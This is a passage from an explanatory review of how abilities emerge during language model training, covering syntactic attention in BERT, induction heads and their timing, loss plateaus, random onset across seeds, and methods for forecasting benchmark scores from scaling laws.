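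### Are the jumps real?

If the metric view is right, the jumps should disappear under continuous scoring. Chen and colleagues replaced UAS with the amount of attention the heads give to the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with p/(p + q), the grammatical sentence's share of the pair's total probability. Both measures still jumped. The loss, which is also continuous, dropped steeply over the same steps.

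The jumps also remained when Chen and colleagues measured time by how much the weights moved. The learning rate doesn't explain the jumps either, because it had finished its initial rise by step 10,000 and was falling steadily when they occurred.

These checks make BERT's acquisition of grammar one of the clearest examples of a jump within a training run that the choice of metric does not explain. They are not direct evidence about jumps between models of different sizes, the kind Schaeffer and colleagues wrote about.

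### Objections to the causal claim

Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between UAS and either BLiMP accuracy or loss across the 25 fully trained MultiBERTs. If syntactic attention causes grammatical ability, one might expect models with higher UAS to have higher BLiMP accuracy.

In the 2024 talk *Misleading Endpoints*, lead author Angelica Chen replied that a structure can shape what a model learns early in training and still look unrelated to performance at the end. The experiments support this reply. BLiMP accuracy varied by only about a point across the 25 finished MultiBERTs, from around 83% to 84%, so there was hardly any difference in ability for UAS to explain. By contrast, suppression lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points at step 100,000 and 13 at step 300,000. In the promoted models, BLiMP accuracy began its steep rise before UAS had levelled off. The model may thus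 need only a certain amount of syntactic attention, and if all 25 MultiBERTs have more than that amount, differences in how much they have would not matter.

A more serious objection is that the penalty may disturb something other than syntactic attention. Chen and colleagues reply that they aimed the penalty as narrowly as they could, and that their conclusion would still hold for a structure closely associated with syntactic attention. They add that when they shifted the structure onset by removing the penalty at different times, the capabilities onset still came after it. This is better evidence than the order of events in an ordinary run, because a coincidental order would probably not persist across these shifts.

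The reply does not address distance, however. Grammatically related words are often neighbours, so penalising attention between them also penalises attention to nearby words, and the suppressed models did attend less to nearby words. Perhaps BLiMP accuracy fell because the models had trouble using local context of any kind. A natural control would be to penalise attention between words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated. If BLiMP accuracy fell much less, the grammatical relation would explain the original drop better than distance. Chen and colleagues do not report such a control.

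The third objection is that the jump may depend on the training settings. Chen and colleagues accept that the jumps might vanish with a better architecture or training algorithm, and they cite earlier work suggesting that sudden changes may come mainly from poorly chosen settings that make training unstable. The settings certainly affect the timing. In the MultiBERTs, which used a similar recipe, the sharp rise in UAS was already over by step 20,000.

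*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024) describes a similar drop in a BERT model trained to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. The loss stayed flat and then fell suddenly, and attention heads developed patterns that made sense for the task. Nothing in the training procedure changed at that point, which makes it less likely that such drops need an outside trigger. However, a different procedure from the start might still have made the loss fall gradually.

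The penalty experiment tests only whether a structure causes an ability. Whether the structure forms suddenly is a separate question, so the evidence that syntactic attention contributes to grammatical ability would still hold even if better settings could smooth out the jump.

### The transition in left-to-right models

Unlike BERT, most current language models use only the words before the one they predict. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) looked for the same transition in three Pythia models and in small GPT-2-style models with at most two layers. They adapted UAS to models in which a word can attend only to earlier words, and they also tracked the copying heads known as induction heads.

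In the Pythia models, UAS jumped at about 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose steeply immediately afterward. This fits the timing that Bayazit and colleagues found for agreement in a larger Pythia model. In the GPT-2 models, however, BLiMP accuracy began to rise at about 4 million tokens, paused at around 32 to 64 million, when UAS was jumping, and then rose again. Some grammatical ability therefore came before syntactic attention, as expected if simple word patterns are enough for the easier sentence pairs.

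Aoyama and Wilcox trained models with several batch sizes and found that the timing of the transition depends on the number of weight updates as well as the amount of text. In one of their cases, a two-layer model trained on four passages at a time made the transition between 16 and 64 million tokens, or between about 4,000 and 16,000 updates if each passage had the full 1,024 tokens. In another, Pythia needed at least eight times as much text but only about 250 updates. Neither a fixed number of tokens nor a fixed number of updates could predict both transitions, though batch size is not the only reason for the gap, because the models also differ in size and training data.

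### Human reading times

Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in a puzzle about human reading. People tend to read a word more slowly if it is hard to predict from the words before it. Researchers measure this difficulty by surprisal, a language model's loss on the word. They then check how much surprisal improves a statistical prediction of reading times that already accounts for word length and frequency.

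As a model trains, its surprisal values predict reading times better at first, then stop improving or get worse, even though its loss keeps falling. Oh and Schuler (2023) found that the peak came at about 2 billion tokens in Pythia models of every size, which suggested that this amount of text might itself matter. Aoyama and Wilcox trained models whose peaks came after very different amounts of text, and found that the timing of the peak tracked the transition in attention heads instead. This held for three collections of reading data but not for a fourth, MECO, which has known errors. A model with no attention layers showed no peak.

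The match is only approximate. In Pythia, UAS jumped at about 512 million tokens, a quarter of the amount at which the fit to reading times peaked. Induction heads formed closer to the peak, between 1 and 2 billion tokens. Some other change could have caused the peak, even though a factor of four looks small on a chart that covers three orders of magnitude.

To find out whether particular heads make the fit worse, Aoyama and Wilcox disabled each head in turn. They then calculated whether the fit improved more when the disabled head was more syntactic, and whether it improved more when the head was better at copying. Doing this for five models, five checkpoints and four sets of reading data gave 200 correlations. More than half were not significant. The others had one sign in most of the GPT-2 models and the opposite sign in most of the Pythia models.

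Aoyama and Wilcox add that no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. This is puzzling, because one of the correlations was 0.7 across 48 heads, which would ordinarily remain significant. But the direction of the effect reversed between model families, so their conclusion that specific heads do not explain the decline is still reasonable.

They also repeated Chen and colleagues' intervention, training two-layer models with the penalty on syntactic attention. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.001), UAS rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, and with a strong one (λ = 0.01) it barely rose. From the usual time of the transition onwards, BLiMP accuracy was highest without a penalty and lowest with the strong one. This result adds important evidence to that from BERT, because it comes from a different kind of model and the harm to grammar grew with the strength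 of the penalty. But it has the same gap, since the penalty again falls on many pairs of neighbouring words.

The penalised models predicted human reading times better by the end of training. Aoyama and Wilcox infer that the transition changes what a model learns afterwards, and that this later learning makes it less like a human reader. But the penalty may improve the fit just by weakening the model, for reasons unrelated to syntax, since larger and longer-trained models tend to fit reading times worse. A similar penalty on copying had mixed effects and made the fit worse on MECO, so not every way of weakening a model helps equally.

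### Tasks with a known solution

Language has no single correct attention pattern, so it is hard to say exactly what the penalty on syntactic attention removes. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, avoided this problem by using a task with a known solution. A small transformer reads 16 numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. If the input starts with 5, 14, 3, the output starts with 5, 2, 0. To calculate each sum, the network only has to attend to the two numbers being added.

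The network quickly learned to copy the first number, and then its loss stayed nearly flat before dropping suddenly. During the flat stretch, between about steps 50 and 150, the share of attention on the correct positions was already rising, so the internal change was gradual and began before the jump in performance.

Gopalani and Hu then intervened during training. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10, the network learned much sooner. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer. The plateau disappeared when they gave a new network the attention weights and embeddings from a fully trained one and trained only the remaining parts. Giving the new network the trained feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately after attention has gathered the information, did not help, and neither did giving it the embeddings without the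 attention weights.

That last comparison is the kind of control the experiments on syntax lack. It shows that the delay came from learning where to attend, and not just that the network learns faster when given part of the answer. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports a similar result on another artificial task, where supplying the correct attention pattern removed the plateau.

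Extra attention to the right positions helped this network, but promoting syntactic attention made BERT worse at predicting words. This is probably because the network needs only the correct pairs for the sum task, whereas predicting a missing word in ordinary text also requires information from words that are not its grammatical neighbours. BERT was also rewarded for syntactic attention throughout training, even when attending elsewhere would have improved its predictions.

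Teaching structure early can still help if the model is free to adapt it later. Hu, Petty and colleagues (*Between Circuits and Chomsky*, 2025) trained models first on artificial languages with dependencies like those in human language, then on ordinary text. With a third fewer tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the same loss as one trained only on ordinary text and generalised better on grammar. Attention heads that formed during the artificial stage remained crucial for the model's performance on tests of syntax. Unlike the suppression experiments, this one added structure, and grammar improved. The evidence is less specific, though, because the artificial languages may also have taught the models other useful things.

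### Evidence from individual constructions

Average BLiMP accuracy can hide differences between constructions. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tracked small models' accuracy on five of the 67 BLiMP tests over the first 2,000 training steps. They divided the sentence pairs in each test by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch", occurred word for word in the training text. Models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on pairs with seen phrases 100 to 900 steps earlier than on pairs with unseen phrases. The delay suggests that a model first learns particular phrases and later applies a more general pattern.

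During the same period, a few attention heads began to attend more strongly from the word that must agree to the word that determines its form, with different heads doing so for different constructions. For most constructions, a continuous measure of the model's preference for the grammatical sentence rose along with accuracy.

This is more detailed evidence than a single UAS figure, but Muckatira and colleagues did not intervene on the heads, so it shows only that the changes coincide. They compared attention at step 100 with attention after the model had learned the construction, and almost any useful pattern would grow over that interval. The delay may also have a simpler cause, since phrases that occur in the training text tend to contain more common words, which models learn earlier. They compared their results with random divisions of the sentence pairs, which rules out an effect of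 group size but not of word frequency.

Interventions on finished models show that some attention heads help models handle particular constructions. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models (2026)* examines sentences like "What did the cats chase?", in which "what" is the object of a verb that comes much later. Strengthening the output of three attention heads in Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model improved its BLiMP accuracy on such constructions, or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum. The same change helped on a separate test of whether models rely on sentence structure or on shallow shortcuts. The heads therefore affect the model's grammatical preferences, but this cannot show whether the model needed them to learn these constructions.

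Attention is also only part of the mechanism. In their study of grammatical transformations, Chen, Miller and colleagues disabled attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. The feed-forward blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect on the model's predictions and the attention heads for 35%. Attention could still determine when an ability appears. In Gopalani and Hu's task, the network could not produce the right sums without its feed-forward layer, but having that layer ready from the start did not shorten the plateau.

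## Attention patterns for copying and what sets the time of their appearance

Copying a phrase from earlier in a text takes a much simpler attention pattern than grammar does. Researchers know how transformers copy, have measured when copying appears during training in dozens of models, and can make it appear earlier or later. This work also connects jumps in ability during training with jumps across model sizes. If larger models tend to learn an attention pattern sooner, and models of every size train for the same number of steps, some small models will finish training before they learn it. Comparing the finished models will then show a jump in ability with size, even if the small ones only needed more training.

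### How an induction head works

An induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer. Suppose that the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token just before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Record of the previous token | none | A | **B** | C | A |

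The current token, at position 5, is B. The induction head compares it with the records in the bottom row, and the match is at position 3, where the token is C. The head therefore attends to position 3 and raises the probability that C comes next. This works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred in the training text, so the head does not rely on a memorised list of common phrases.

All the heads in a layer run at the same time, so the records have to come from an earlier layer. An ordinary one-layer transformer therefore cannot form this pair of heads.

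To detect induction heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention that each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed it in the first copy. Because the sequence is random, memorised phrases do not help.

### The 2022 discovery

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers throughout training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The loss briefly fell more steeply in the same window, leaving a visible bump in the curve.

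In-context learning also improved sharply in this window. Olsson and colleagues used the term more broadly than researchers who test models with solved examples. They measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 before the window and about 0.4 after it. A difference of 0.4 corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The difference stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was similar in models of different sizes.

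The changes on individual tokens looked like copying. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" where the name had already appeared several times. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector k from each position. They replaced the key at position j with a mixture:

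new key = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

Each head has its own value of s, a number between 0 and 1 that is learned during training. The mixture gives every position some information about the previous token, so an induction head no longer needs an earlier layer to supply it. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise barely acquire, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

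Olsson and colleagues also disabled induction heads in small attention-only models, and almost all in-context learning disappeared. Their evidence for large models was weaker. They had no such tests for the largest ones and only about 15 checkpoints per run, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. They also suggested that models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce other mechanisms besides induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later found that a different set of heads contributes most when a model picks up a task from solved examples. Induction heads therefore explain copying well, but probably not everything that people call in-context learning.

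### Stages in the geometry of the loss

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the two heads form one after the other in a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the loss determines the weights.

Near a minimum, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum's is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε, where λ is the local learning coefficient. If a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², these settings form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect, they form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. When λ is low, the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss much, and in that sense the network is simpler.

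Nobody can measure this volume directly in a real network. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient by randomly nudging the weights around each checkpoint and recording how much the loss rose. They placed the boundaries between stages where the coefficient briefly stopped changing:

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | common pairs of tokens |
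| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common longer phrases, and the use of token positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | induction heads |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | no clear change found |

Preparation for copying started earlier than the table suggests. During the second stage, the heads that would later work together began to write to and read from the same parts of the internal state. Neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs had measurably shifted toward copying yet.

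The method can detect a change even when researchers don't know in advance what structure to look for, which a measure like UAS cannot do. Runs with other seeds went through similar stages. But the model was tiny and had no feed-forward layers, and the only evidence is that the coefficient and the model's structure changed at about the same times. Hoogland and colleagues call this suggestive and leave the causal question to future work.

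### What a network does during a plateau

In the number-summing task that Gopalani and Hu used, the network's outputs became repetitive during the plateau, while attention to the correct positions was building up. Within about 50 steps, it was giving the same token at neighbouring positions about 80% of the time. Its internal states at different output positions also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction), which left it little basis for giving different answers at those positions.

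The collapse happened only after the attention layer. When the experimenters strengthened attention to the correct positions from the start of training, similarity peaked briefly at only about 0.6. Repetition also seems easy to learn, since the loss had no noticeable plateau when the right answer was the first input token repeated.

Networks usually solved an easy part of the task during the plateau. When adding numbers of up to four digits, for example, they first learned to predict whether the leading digit of the sum was 0 or 1.

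Real language models go through a similar collapse, but very early in training. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. The models often produced only repeated line breaks. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that, at step 100, nearly all of a model's output was "the", commas and full stops.

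Only the repetition and the collapse have been confirmed in language models. The evidence of partial solutions and the evidence that slow learning of attention prolongs the plateau both come from Gopalani and Hu's small networks.

The plateau before induction heads form seems to end because of gradual changes in the weights, rather than a sudden change in the training data or a few special batches. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training passages contributed most to these heads. The passages were spread evenly over training, although the heads' scores jumped within a short window. Swapping influential passages from earlier or later stages into that window also worked better than swapping in random ones. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples in the window.

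### Predicting when induction heads form

The number of tokens before induction heads form varies greatly from one training recipe to another. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, showed that two settings account for most of this variation: the batch size B, which is the number of passages per weight update, and the context length C, which is the number of tokens per passage. They fitted a formula for the number of updates U before the steep rise in prefix-matching scores begins:

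U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The fit used 35 models, including six Pythia models. For six of the settings, they trained models with three seeds each, which gives a sense of the formula's accuracy:

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
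| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

According to the formula, doubling the batch size makes the heads appear after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. This explains why Aoyama and Wilcox had earlier found that neither updates nor tokens alone could predict when the heads appear. For Pythia's settings, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens.

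Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is updates times batch size times context length (U × B × C), so batch size and context length are factors in both the predicted and observed values. A fairer test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit, where the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance. That is still impressive for a forecast that uses no information from the training run.

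Model size had no significant effect on when these patterns appeared, across a range from 50 million to about 7 billion parameters. A tenfold increase in size could plausibly mean anywhere from 26% fewer updates to 33% more before they appear, so a large effect is unlikely.

Researchers can easily date induction heads too late, because many models have no early checkpoints. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found these heads in place by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, 20 billion in OLMoE and 23 billion in OLMo. These figures are upper limits set by the spacing of the checkpoints, so they do not show that the heads formed later in OLMoE and OLMo than in Pythia.

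### Repetition in the training text

Copying is useful only if text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues separated two aspects of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

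They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. Induction heads formed when the reliability was above roughly

0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The boundary is 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5. Reliability matters more than frequency. The heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the values reversed, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. If a repeated token rarely has the same successor, copying usually gives the wrong answer.

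In natural text, repetition affected how strong the heads became but had no significant effect on when they started to form. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed them, and over 95% of passages that short contained no repeated pair.

The advantage of long contexts may eventually reverse. A longer passage gives the model more tokens per update and more repetition, but also more wrong places to attend. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) isolates this last effect in an artificial recall task, where longer contexts delayed learning. Aoyama and colleagues saw hints of a similar delay at their longest contexts, so their formula may fail for models trained on much longer passages.

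### Random onset in the Pythia models

Induction heads form at predictable times, but abilities that depend on attention can be much less regular. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. They used four tasks:

- copying the last token of a long string when it appears a second time
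- completing a word that has already occurred, such as "attention" after "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- working out that "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary"

Each test was a single prompt. The researchers counted an ability as present if the correct token ranked first at the end of training, and dated its onset to the first checkpoint where that token ranked first.

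Onset times varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned the string-copying task, while all ten seeds learned it at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Even small models learned early to complete a repeated word, but many models around GPT-2's size never learned the task with Mary and John.

Accuracy counts a prediction as correct only if the correct token ranks first, which is the kind of all-or-nothing criterion that defenders of the metric view criticise. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, accuracy improved later than the correct token's average rank, and one model seemed to fail when measured by accuracy even though the average rank had improved abruptly.

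Baherwani and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability of the correct token. It stayed very small and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, so the jump was not just an effect of ranking. But early progress can be hard to see on a probability chart too. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred looks flat, although the loss on that token falls from 13.8 to 4.6. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so "abrupt" here means within about 0.7% of training.

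Using single prompts also makes the jumps look sharper. Baherwani and colleagues found that onset times differ between prompts for the same task, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. In a follow-up with several strings, they included only models that had learned to copy all of them, which left seven of the ten largest, so whether a training run counts as having an ability can depend on the example used to test it.

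Chance also affects where in the network the heads form. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three baseline runs with different seeds had induction heads in a total of 12 places, none of them shared by all three runs. Runs that started from a model already trained on English had induction heads in only four places, three of which were shared by all the runs. These runs also had an early advantage over the baseline in perplexity, which peaked at about 30% and mostly disappeared as the baseline formed its own induction heads.

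### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

To find out what had changed at onset, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one just before it. They ran the same prompt through both, then replaced the attention pattern of one head at a time in the earlier model with that head's pattern from the later model, leaving everything else unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, then replaced the patterns of the top 16 together.

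The transplant recovered most of the improvement. In the copying task, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. Transplanting more heads helped more, so the ability depended on more than one head.

This is strong evidence that the earlier model could already do most of the remaining computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. It is more direct than the finding that syntactic attention forms shortly before grammar improves, because here the patterns themselves produced the ability. However, the researchers chose the heads using the same prompt they used to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate the effect. The heads that mattered for different strings overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance, but in one run the overlap was barely above chance.

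### Why some attention patterns are hard to learn

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to study what makes a pattern hard to learn. In one, a version of sparse parity, a network reads 16 bits and outputs 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, which the network has to identify. The network learned the output bits one at a time, with a sudden drop in loss for each, and the order varied between random seeds.

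Difficulty depended on the number of input bits and how many of them the network had to attend to. With eight input bits, it could learn any version of the task. With 16, the hardest versions used about half of the bits. With 32, it almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one bit or on all of them.

The number of possible choices is a plausible explanation. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32, but only one way to choose them all. A partly correct choice also doesn't help predict parity, since a single missing bit makes the answer unpredictable.

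The other task isolated the effect of context length. The network had to predict each row of coloured cells from the rows before it. Each cell's colour depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. As the rows got longer, the loss curves changed from smooth to abrupt. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps, although the rule was no more complicated. When the researchers biased attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau in the loss shrank to about 100 steps for rows of any length.

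Adding attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head is another chance to find the right pattern, which could be why larger models learn sooner. But adding layers made the parity task harder. Larger Pythia models have more layers as well as more heads, and nobody has varied the two separately in that suite.

The results on sparsity, row length and the number of heads come from these small networks. In both tasks the correct positions were fixed, but an induction head has to find a different position in every text, so the same factors may not matter equally for copying.

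### From onset times to jumps across scale

Random onset times and a fixed amount of training are enough to produce a jump across scale. Here are invented onset times for five runs at each of four model sizes:

| Model size | Onset in each run (thousands of steps) | Learned by step 40,000 | By step 143,000 | By step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, 170, 210, 260, 340 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
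| 2 | 60, 110, 150, 190, 250 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | 30, 55, 80, 120, 160 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | 10, 20, 35, 50, 90 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

As model size increases, the median onset falls from 210,000 steps to 150,000, 80,000 and 35,000, with no threshold. If a developer trained only the median run at each size and stopped at step 143,000, where Pythia's training ends, the two smaller models would fail and the two larger ones would succeed, so the ability would seem to require a model of at least the third size. If training stopped at step 40,000, the ability would seem to require the fourth size. If it continued to step 300,000, the median run would succeed at every size and the apparent jump between sizes would disappear.

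This gives the chance view a possible mechanism. Zhao and colleagues found that finished runs of one size can split into successes and failures. Some of the failed runs may have been ones that would have learned the ability with more training. If so, the success rate would rise with size because larger models learn earlier.

Induction heads form abruptly during training, but they don't produce a jump between smaller and larger models. They form early and at about the same step in models of very different sizes, so every model with enough layers and an ordinary amount of training has them by the end. This is why Olsson and colleagues found similar in-context learning scores across sizes.

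Model size has no effect on when induction heads appear, but it does affect string copying, which depends on similar attention patterns. The findings may differ because the studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues dated the first steep rise in a head's attention score, while Baherwani and colleagues required a whole model to rank the right token first at the end of a particular string. A basic copying head might form at the same time in all models, and the larger ones might then need less further training to use it reliably on harder prompts.

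Late onset does not explain every failure. A one-layer transformer will not form an ordinary induction head however long it trains, and some of the small Pythia models may also be unable to learn a task. A run that ended without an ability looks the same whether the model needed more training or could never have learned it. Continuing the failed runs would help distinguish these cases, but the learning rate usually falls during training, so a run that still failed might have succeeded under a schedule planned for longer training. It would be better to train many small models from scratch for longer and see whether the success rate keeps rising or levels off below 100%.

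## Methods for predicting an ability before it appears

Researchers could fit a formula for induction heads because they knew what to look for and had dozens of models that had formed them. To forecast an ability that no model has yet shown, they must extrapolate from smaller models or earlier checkpoints. This is much easier when the weaker models already do a little better than guessing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) calls the harder case "emergence prediction", in which every available model is still at chance and the forecaster must estimate when that will change.

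### From loss to test score in two steps

Developers can predict a large model's loss fairly accurately from the losses of small ones. The two-step method first predicts the loss on the correct answers to a test, then converts that loss into accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used these two formulas:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

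accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to small models. The second formula is an S-curve. Suppose each question on a test has four options, with b = 25%, a = 75%, k = 8 and L₀ = 1. A model with a loss of 1.5 scores 26%, barely above guessing, and one with a loss of 1.0 scores 62.5%. Near a loss of 1.0, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 7 points. If all the small models score around 26%, many different S-curves fit them equally well, so the method works poorly just before a jump.

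Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the small models took about 1% of the compute used for the two large ones. On four of eight tasks, including MMLU, both predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. The average error over all eight tasks was about 4 points.

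The predictions were worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where they missed the true accuracy by about 17% of its value. Using the loss on general web text as the intermediate step reduced this error to 1.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. But it raised the error on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0% for the larger model, so the best intermediate loss depends on the task. Prediction errors tended to be larger on tasks where a small model's loss fluctuated more between checkpoints (a correlation of 0.82), so these fluctuations gave some warning of a poor prediction.

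On MMLU, Bhagia and colleagues scored the text of each answer, which reveals progress even in small models. They left out the format in which models answer by letter, an ability they note appears only in models with several billion parameters. Their success on MMLU therefore does not show that the method can predict the jump discussed earlier.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors in the two steps compound, and that it is better to predict accuracy directly from training compute C:

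−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. On twelve benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues' predictions for models with up to 6.7 times more compute were off by 2 points on average. Bhagia and colleagues' one-step predictions from model size and data were off by over 30 points on average, but they used a different formula and extrapolated much further, since the larger OLMo 2 model used about 200 times the compute of the largest small run. The direct method has therefore worked only on a much easier problem. It also cannot predict when an ability first appears, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that were already at least 5 points above guessing.

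*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the usual fit for reducing a model to its average loss and assuming one S-curve per task. It instead trains a neural network to predict future accuracy from the language model's losses on individual tokens and its past scores. If all the past scores are at chance, however, any sign of a coming ability has to come from the token losses.

### How often the fits hold

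Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores either got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were noisy.

"Predictable" here means close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task that follows an S-curve therefore counts as unpredictable, even though the second step of Bhagia and colleagues' method might fit it. For this reason, the 39% does not estimate how many abilities are unpredictable by any method. It does show that successful predictions on a few chosen benchmarks are little evidence that predictions will succeed on another.

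The trends also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell with scale in one study but improved steadily in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and other settings. On a different test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

Poor tuning of small models can make scaling look unpredictable, which may explain some failed predictions. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried different training settings, such as the learning rate, on models with as few as 4 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not see a scaling law for loss. It was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best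 loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

Better tuning improves the first step of a two-step forecast, predicting loss, but not necessarily the second, predicting abilities from that loss. The 2026 study relies on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their training data are the same. This helps researchers compare two designs, since the one with the lower loss should also be more capable. But as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't let researchers predict which abilities a given loss will bring.

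Most of these tests also use fairly easy benchmarks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that nobody had tested the earlier methods on harder reasoning problems, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

A model can give the correct option the same probability on two questions and get only one of them right:

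| | Correct option | Wrong options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | right |
| Second question | 0.40 | 0.55, 0.03, 0.02 | wrong |

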